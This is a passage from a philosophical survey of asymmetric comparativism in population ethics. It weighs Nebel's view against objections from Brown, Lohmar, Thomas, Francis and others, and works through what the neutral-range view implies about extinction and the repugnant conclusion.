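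If we replace the twins with two aspects of one person's good, the example gives us no reason to think that a life could be better for her than nonexistence without being better in either aspect, because both twins are better off in one respect, their health. Nebel points out that his argument is compatible with the claim that an outcome can't be better in any respect unless it is better in some respect for someone. We also can't rebuild the argument with nonexistence as the original outcome. Nonexistence cancels every good, so swapping the aspects changes nothing, and on Nebel's view no life is better than nonexistence in any aspect.

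The corresponding principle about risk may face a stronger challenge. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, examines the principle that if we prefer one lottery to another, we must prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. It would imply that a gamble among good lives cannot be better for someone than certain nonexistence. Lederman proves that this principle conflicts with Independence when preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of options. Independence is the standard axiom that our preference between two lotteries should not change when we mix each with the same third lottery in the same proportions.

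*A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024) describes another conflict, between the principle about lotteries and a principle that connects overall value with what is better for each person. The two conflict even without incomparability if there are infinitely many possible outcomes and the populations are infinite or unboundedly large. Lederman also constructs a consistent theory that keeps the principle about lotteries but gives up Independence, a standard part of decision theory. Nebel could adopt a theory of that kind if he gave up Independence too. His inference about the aspects of a life whose course is certain doesn't depend on the principle about lotteries.

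### Brown's test of consistency

In *Better never to have been believed*, Brown (2011) argues that Benatar's view is incoherent. Benatar counts both pleasure and pain when he compares two lives of the same person, but only pain when he compares a life with nonexistence. Brown imagines that Jemima might never exist, might exist without pleasure or pain, or might exist with only pleasure. On Brown's reading, Benatar must say that each life is just as good as nonexistence, even though the life with pleasure is better than the life without it.

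Benatar replied that he ranks nonexistence above a life with neither pleasure nor pain. Brown (2013), in *Reply to Benatar*, repaired the example by giving Jemima some pleasure in one life and more in the other, with no pain in either. Benatar had written that we should be indifferent between a purely good life and never existing. He must then treat both lives as equally good as never existing, even though one is better than the other.

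Nebel avoids this problem because he says good lives are incommensurable with nonexistence, not equal to it in value. Two things can both be incommensurable with a third even if one is better than the other, as with the cellist's life before and after we add a pleasant holiday.

Draper has more trouble with Brown's original example. A life with neither pleasure nor pain seems equal to nonexistence by both of Draper's standards. A life of pure pleasure is better than that life, so it should also be better than nonexistence, but Draper's method makes the two incomparable. Nebel avoids the problem by denying that any life is exactly as good as nonexistence.

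Brown also lists six claims, all about what is better or worse for Jemima, that cannot all be true:

1. Some life is worse than nonexistence.
2. Not every life is worse than nonexistence.
3. If some but not all lives are worse than nonexistence, some life is at least as good as nonexistence.
4. For every life, there is a better one.
5. If one thing is better than a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, the first is better than the third.
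6. No life is better than nonexistence.

The first three claims imply that some life is at least as good as nonexistence. The fourth implies that another life is better than that one. It then follows from the fifth that this second life is better than nonexistence, which contradicts the sixth. Symmetric comparativists reject the sixth claim, and noncomparativists reject the first. Brown thinks Benatar has to give up the fifth and Fehige the fourth.

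Nebel rejects the third. Brown, writing before Nebel, called this move arbitrary, asking why the only lives we can compare with nonexistence should be the worse ones. Nebel's theory of conditional goods gives an answer, but someone who doubts that cancelling a good is better than frustrating it will still find the move arbitrary.

### Lohmar's objections

Lohmar directs his arguments at Benatar and mentions Nebel only in a note, but he thinks they apply to any similar asymmetry. Nebel has to deny Lohmar's claim, discussed above, that the values of two states for a person must determine which is better for her. Lohmar also objects that Benatar ranks nonexistence above some very good lives, although nonexistence is not good for anyone. He finds this absurd, because anything better than something good must be good too. Nebel avoids this problem because he ranks nonexistence above bad lives but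 never above good ones, and something can be better than a bad life without being good.

Lohmar's other new argument concerns a chain of births. Suppose each person's life contains 1 unit of pleasure and 1 of pain, and having a child gives the parent 3 more units of pleasure. On Benatar's view, the first birth is good on balance, because it benefits the parent by 3 and harms the child by only 1, since the child's pleasure doesn't count in favour of creating her. Once the child exists, her pleasure does count, so the same calculation favours her having a child, and so on. But if we assess a million births together from the start, they benefit one existing person by 3 and harm a million new people by 1 each, so the whole series is terrible even though each birth is good when it happens.

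On Nebel's view, these harms do not accumulate, because everyone in the chain who has a child has a good life, which is not worse for her than nonexistence. The only possible exception is the last person, whose pleasure and pain balance. Lohmar directs the argument at any theory on which good things never count when we compare a life with nonexistence. For Nebel they do count, because they can make the difference between a bad life, which is worse than nonexistence, and a good one, which is not.

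We can build a chain of births that comes closer to Nebel. Suppose each child will have a good life and become the parent of the next, and each birth benefits the child's parent by 3 but harms the founder of the family by 1. Someone who counts only gains and losses to people who already exist will approve of each birth, for a net gain of 2. But if she considers a thousand births in advance, she will count only the founder, who ends up worse off by 997, and will reject the series. This reasoning assumes that when a change is neither better nor worse for the people created, we can ignore them and add up the gains and losses to everyone else. Nebel rejects that assumption when he denies that pseudodominated options must be worse.

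## What would the view imply about the long-term future?

Asymmetric comparativism is a view about how a life compares with nonexistence for the person who would live it. To judge whether a long human future would be better than a short one, we also need a ranking of whole populations. Nebel doesn't supply one, but in a note he suggests two theories that an asymmetric comparativist might adopt. One is Rabinowicz's theory, with every critical level from zero upwards in its range, and the other is a restricted form of the view that average welfare is what matters. Nebel doesn't work out what either theory implies about the future, but we can do so for the first with simple arithmetic.

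### The neutral-range view

A population's score at a critical level c is its total welfare minus c times the number of people. On the neutral-range view, one population is better than another if and only if it scores higher at every c of zero or more.

The lead of population X over population Y at a given c is

(total welfare in X − total welfare in Y) − c × (number of people in X − number in Y).

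Several results follow:

1. If X and Y are the same size, c drops out, and the one with more total welfare is better.
2. If X is larger, its lead shrinks as c rises and eventually becomes negative. So a larger population is never better than a smaller one.
3. A larger population is worse than a smaller one if and only if its total welfare is lower. In that case it trails when c is zero and falls further behind as c rises.

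This relation is transitive, because if one population is better than a second at every critical level, and the second is better than a third at every critical level, then the first is also better than the third at every critical level. But it is incomplete, since a larger population with at least as much total welfare is neither better nor worse than a smaller one. The view therefore avoids the repugnant conclusion, though it doesn't imply that a vast population of barely good lives is worse than a small, very happy one.

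We get the pattern that Nebel defends if we apply the same test to one person and give nonexistence a score of zero. A bad life scores below zero at every c, so it is worse than nonexistence. A good life scores above zero when c is low and below zero when c is high, so it is incommensurable with nonexistence.

### Extinction and the quality of future lives

Thomas asks how bad it would be if an asteroid wiped out humanity. About eight billion people would die, and perhaps 10^16 future people would never live. If we go by total welfare, the second loss is far greater. Even a one-in-a-million chance of 10^16 extra lives amounts to ten billion expected lives, more than are alive today.

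On the neutral-range view, neither the loss of good future lives nor, more surprisingly, the eight billion deaths make extinction worse than survival. Suppose each person alive has a lifetime welfare of 80 if the asteroid misses and 40 if it hits, and each future person would have 80. Survival's advantage over extinction is then 40 for each present person plus 80 − c for each future person. With so many future people, the sum is negative once c is even slightly above 80, so the two outcomes are incommensurable. If nobody could have had children anyway, the same deaths would have made the outcome worse.

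The view doesn't favour extinction either. It implies that extinction is better than survival only if survival would bring less total welfare, which requires a great deal of future misery, not just a few bad lives among many good ones.

On this view, improving the lives of a fixed number of future people makes things better. So does preventing bad lives, since the population is then smaller and has more total welfare. But the view is badly wrong about larger populations. It implies that a billion and one people in bliss, at 100 each, are not better than a billion people in hell, at −100 each, because the blissful population is larger. The blissful population is worse only at critical levels above 200 billion, but the range of critical levels has no upper limit.

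The obvious repair is to cap the range of critical levels. With a cap of 100, the blissful future is better than the hellish one. But adding a life above the cap now makes the world better, so the best lives are no longer neutral. Nebel could allow this if such lives made the world better without being better for the people who live them. The cap does not help in the asteroid case, where extinction is still better than survival at critical levels between 80 and 100.

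### Greedy neutrality

The deaths don't count against extinction because of what Broome calls greedy neutrality. In a smaller example, ten people could each have a welfare of 5, or they could each have 4 and a hundred more people would exist at 1. The larger population scores higher when c is below 0.9 and lower when c is above 0.9, so the outcomes are incommensurable. Adding the hundred people is therefore not worse overall, even though it is worse for the original ten and, on asymmetric comparativism, better for nobody. Even if the original ten fell to −4 each, total welfare would rise from 50 to 60, so the outcome still wouldn't be worse, although ten good lives had become bad.

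Broome rejects the neutrality of good lives because it would be "able to swallow up bad things and neutralize them", as quoted in Southan's *Summary*.

The difficulty is worse under uncertainty. Suppose a policy benefits present people by a total of b and adds D people to the expected future population, with an average welfare of w. If we use expected numbers and expected welfare, the policy changes the score by b + D(w − c). If D is positive, this change is negative when c is high enough, so the policy is never better than doing nothing, however large the benefit. If D is negative, the policy is better only if b exceeds the total expected welfare of the people who will not exist. Most large policies probably affect how many people will live, and on this view none that raise the expected population, even slightly, would make things better.

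Rabinowicz replies in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality* that greediness is acceptable. Since he understands incommensurability in terms of permissible preferences, each critical level can be seen as one permissible way of weighing additional people. Someone who uses a low level may prefer the hundred extra lives despite the loss to the original ten, while someone who uses a high level may not. This explains the greediness, but it also requires us to accept that someone may reasonably prefer the outcome in which ten happy people become miserable.

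Qizilbash also defends neutrality against Broome in *On Parity and the Intuition of Neutrality*. He considers views on which adding people leaves the world "on a par" with how it was before. One of these views treats parity as rough equality. Broome objects to this view on the grounds that the neutral range is wide, and Qizilbash argues that its defenders can interpret or adjust the view to meet the objection. But the range Nebel suggests includes every level of wellbeing above zero, and it is hard to see how the most wonderful possible life could be only roughly as good as no life.

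### Thomas's theory of choice

Thomas avoids greediness by asking what we ought to choose rather than which outcome is better. He treats the procreation asymmetry as a claim about complaints. If we create someone with a bad life, she has a complaint against us, but if we fail to create a happy person, nobody has a complaint.

This leaves open whether we may create happy people at a cost to those who exist anyway. On a "soft" view we may, because the good lives can justify the cost even though they cannot require us to accept it. On a "hard" view we may not. The neutral-range view gives the soft answer, at least if we may choose any option that isn't worse than another. Thomas develops a hard theory, which he thinks is probably the more popular kind. To choose between two outcomes, we add up the following considerations:

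1. The effect on the total welfare of people who exist in both outcomes.
2. The difference in welfare between the people who exist in only one outcome and an equal number of those who exist only in the other.
3. The welfare of any excess people in the larger population, but only if their lives would be bad.

In the case of the ten people, we ignore the hundred newcomers because they are all excess and their lives are good, so we ought to leave the ten at 5. We ought to stop the asteroid because it would kill people who exist whatever we do. The second consideration also makes the blissful future preferable to the hellish one, since the one extra person no longer matters.

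The price is that "ought to choose" is no longer transitive. We can see this in a case with one existing person and one possible person:

| | Existing person | Possible person |
|---|---|---|
| First option | 5 | Ω |
| Second option | 4 | 10 |
| Third option | 6 | 1 |

On the hard theory, we ought to choose the first option over the second, because the second leaves the existing person worse off by 1. We ought to choose the second over the third, because the same people exist and the total is higher. But we ought to choose the third over the first, because it benefits the existing person. Thomas suggests borrowing methods from voting theory, where majority preferences can form similar cycles. The neutral-range view avoids this cycle by making the first option incommensurable with the other two. Each theory has a drawback, so which one we prefer may depend on whether greediness or intransitivity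 seems worse.

To extend his theory to risky choices, Thomas relies on three principles. The first is that all that matters about a person is how likely she is to get each pair of welfare levels from the two options. The second is that all that matters about a possible state of the world is how many people would get each pair. The third is that multiplying the number of people with the same pattern of interests makes no difference. Thomas proves that, given these principles, what we ought to do in risk-free cases settles what we ought to do in risky ones. In his own theory, we then replace numbers of people and total welfare with their expected values.

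An example from Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley's *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (2021) shows how much this changes the case for preventing extinction. They cite an estimate that a $20 billion system for deflecting asteroids could halve a one-in-a-million risk of extinction this century. On their figure of 100 trillion expected future people, the system would save 50 million lives in expectation, at $400 each. If we count only the eight billion people now alive, it would save 4,000, at $5 million each.

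Greaves and colleagues grant that extinction would matter much less on asymmetric views. They argue that people who hold such views should still prioritize the long term, because we can also affect how good the future will be, for instance by limiting climate change or influencing the values of advanced AI systems. Thomas similarly thinks that many versions of the asymmetry will require sacrifices from the present generation, and that a great many will support efforts to reduce how many future lives are bad and how bad they are.

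### The intrapersonal addition paradox

Asymmetric comparativism blocks the usual argument for the repugnant conclusion. In his companion paper, Nebel gives another argument for it, based on what is good for one person under uncertainty.

A couple can conceive only one possible child, Sally. They have three options:

| | With a very small probability | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble | Wonderful life | Never exists |
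| Improved gamble | Even better life | Barely good life |
| Sure thing | Slightly better than barely good | Slightly better than barely good |

The Probable Addition Principle says that one prospect is better for a person than another if it would make her better off in every outcome where she would have existed anyway, and give her a good life in every outcome where she would not have. So the improved gamble is better for Sally than the gamble. If the chance of a wonderful life is tiny enough, the sure thing is better for her than the improved gamble, since it would be reckless to accept almost certain discomfort for a one-in-a-googolplex chance of such a life. The sure thing is therefore better for her than the gamble.

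This isn't repugnant in itself, but Nebel shows that it leads to the repugnant conclusion. Suppose that a one-in-three chance is small enough for the argument to work. A world in which only Ann exists, with a wonderful life, is as good as one in which only Bob does, or only Cat, or only Dan. It is therefore as good as a fair lottery that gives one of Bob, Cat and Dan a wonderful life and doesn't create the other two. But each of those three would be better off with a guaranteed life that is barely good. According to a principle called Weak Pareto for Equal Risk, a prospect is better overall if it is better for everyone who might exist and there is no risk of inequality. So three barely good lives are better than the lottery, and hence better than Ann's wonderful life. With smaller chances and more people, the same reasoning yields the full repugnant conclusion.

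Asymmetric comparativists have good reason to reject the Probable Addition Principle. Francis (2023), in *Intrapersonal Arguments for the Repugnant Conclusion*, shows that noncomparativists should reject it if they accept the Sure Thing Principle, which lets us ignore states in which two prospects have the same result. His reasoning applies equally to asymmetric comparativists. Suppose we toss a coin to settle a person's prospects:

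| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First prospect | 5 | Never exists |
| Second prospect | 6 | 5 |
| Third prospect | 5 | 6 |

The Probable Addition Principle implies that the second prospect is better for her than the first. The third is as good as the second, so it is also better than the first. But the first and third differ only if the coin lands tails, so the Sure Thing Principle implies that a life at 6 is better for her than never existing. Noncomparativists and asymmetric comparativists both deny this.

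However, rejecting the principle is not simple. Nebel points out that the obvious argument for it relies on pseudodominance, which he rejects, but he offers a better one. Starting from the gamble, it seems to be an improvement to accept a small enough risk of a slightly bad life in return for making Sally's wonderful life better still. It also seems to be an improvement to then replace the slightly bad life with a wonderful one and give Sally a barely good life in the case where she would not have existed. Together, these changes produce the improved gamble.

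Francis doubts the second step, which changes the life Sally would have if she existed from almost certainly excellent to almost certainly mediocre. Someone who applies the neutral-range test to Sally's prospects will also reject this step, because a high critical level counts against giving her more chances to exist.

But Francis then replaces the Probable Addition Principle with his Conditional Value Principle, which is harder to deny. On this principle, a prospect on which a person's life will be good if she exists is better for her than one on which it will be bad if she exists. From this and some modest assumptions, including Weak Pareto for Equal Risk, he again derives the repugnant conclusion. The neutral-range test conflicts with the new principle too, because it implies that a guaranteed life at 1 is no better for Sally than a 1% chance of a life at −100 and a 99% chance of nonexistence.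 An asymmetric comparativist can say this consistently, since the good life is incommensurable with nonexistence, but it is still very hard to believe.

Francis thinks the only serious way to avoid the repugnant conclusion is to give up Weak Pareto for Equal Risk. He adds that the principle itself has uncomfortable results. Suppose there are many groups of ten billion possible people, and we must choose between two prospects. The first makes it almost certain that one group will exist with excellent lives, with a tiny chance that all the groups will exist with barely good ones. The second makes it almost certain that one group will exist with barely good lives, with the same tiny chance that all the groups will exist with excellent ones. We can choose numbers that make the second prospect slightly better for each person, and the principle then ranks it higher. The neutral-range view also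 ranks it higher if we use expected values.

Nebel considers another way to block the paradox, which leads to the second theory in his note. We could judge a prospect by a person's expected welfare *given that she exists*. The gamble is then better for Sally than the improved gamble. The rule is absurd for bad lives, because it can favour certain misery over a small chance of slightly worse misery. Asymmetric comparativism provides a principled reason to restrict the rule to prospects whose expected welfare, given existence, isn't negative. Combined with Nebel's other principles, the restricted rule implies that if everyone within each population is equally well off, and no one has a bad life, the population with higher welfare per person is better, whatever its size.

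The trouble is that the rule can recommend a prospect that is certain to turn out worse. Here two people, i and j, might exist, and the four states are equally likely:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | i at 19 | j at 19 | i at 1 | j at 1 |
| B | i at 20 | j at 20 | Both at 2 | Both at 2 |

Given that they exist, each person can expect 10 from A and only 8 from B, so A is better for both. But in every state, whoever exists in A would have been better off in B. Nebel is inclined to reject the rule for this reason, but rejecting it removes his main argument for the averaging theory. He considers the paradox unsolved.

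### An argument against incomparability

The neutral-range view also conflicts with a principle about lotteries. In *Share the Sugar*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) argue that if some outcomes are incomparable, two plausible principles cannot both be true. Negative Dominance, a version of the principle that Lederman examined, says that if one lottery is better than another, at least one of its outcomes must be at least as good as some outcome of the other lottery. Personal Good implies that a lottery is better overall than another if it gives someone better prospects and nobody worse ones, provided that everyone has the same chance of existing in both.

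Their argument covers cases in which one of the incomparable "lives" is nonexistence. Suppose a coin toss decides who exists:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First lottery | Only Pat exists, at 5 | Only Quinn exists, at 5 |
| Second lottery | Pat at 6, Quinn at 5 | Nobody exists |

Pat and Quinn each have an even chance of existing in either lottery. The second lottery is better for Pat and just as good for Quinn, so by Personal Good it is better. But on the neutral-range view, neither a world with two happy people nor an empty world is better than a world with one happy person. Each outcome of the second lottery is incommensurable with each outcome of the first, so by Negative Dominance the second lottery is not better.

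Tarsney and colleagues think defenders of incomparability would most naturally give up Negative Dominance. They suggest a weaker principle, which requires only that every admissible way of completing the ranking puts some outcome of the better lottery above some outcome of the other. The neutral-range view satisfies this in the example if we treat each critical level as one way of completing the ranking. At critical levels below 6, the world with two people beats either world with one, and at 6 and above, the empty world does. Giving up Negative Dominance doesn't force Nebel to say that a gamble among good lives is better for someone than nonexistence, because such a gamble still scores below zero at high critical levels.

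### Do people who never exist lose anything?

Jeff McMahan thinks that human extinction would be the worst practically possible outcome, partly because of the people who would never live. *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?* (Roberts 2025) examines his case. McMahan uses Jonathan Glover's example of a pill that makes everyone alive better off but infertile. If taking the pill would make things worse, the reason must involve people who could have had good lives. McMahan holds that these people matter for their own sakes and that existence would benefit them, although he denies that it would be *better* for them than nonexistence.

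On the neutral-range view, taking the pill is neither better nor worse, as long as the lost lives would have contained more welfare than the pill adds. Thomas's hard theory has the more troubling implication that we ought to take the pill, because it benefits existing people and prevents only good lives.

Roberts accepts that possible people matter and that a good life is better for a person than nonexistence. But she argues that extinction is bad only follows if a loss can also count against an outcome in which the person who suffers it never exists. She proposes that a loss counts against an outcome only if the person exists in it. A miserable child's loss therefore counts against creating her, but a happy child's loss does not count against the choice not to create her. Roberts and Nebel both treat the two children differently, but she limits which losses matter morally, whereas he denies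 that the happy child loses anything by not existing.

McMahan objects that if happy lives don't count in favour of creating people, we would have to leave a distant planet empty even if most of its inhabitants would flourish and only a minority would be miserable. Roberts replies that settling the planet is permissible because each possible person has a good chance of a good life, but she accepts that the settled world would be worse than the empty one. An asymmetric comparativist who adopts the neutral-range view can deny that the settled world would be worse, because its total welfare would be positive.

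McMahan sees a dilemma. If our reason to create happy people is weak, our reason to prevent extinction is weaker than many believe, but if it is strong, we will often have a duty to have children. Asymmetric comparativists who accept the procreation asymmetry avoid this duty, but they cannot cite what future people would gain by existing as a reason to prevent extinction.

They could still appeal to impersonal goods. At the end of his paper on Sally, Nebel speculates that we may value love, creative work and sophisticated pleasures mainly as impersonal goods, and not because they are good for the people who enjoy them. Francis thinks excellent lives must have such impersonal value if we are right to reject the repugnant conclusion. Extinction could then be bad because it would end these goods, even if it was not worse for anyone who never came to exist. Nebel is uncomfortable with this idea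 because he finds it morally perverse to care more about what people's lives contain than about the people themselves.
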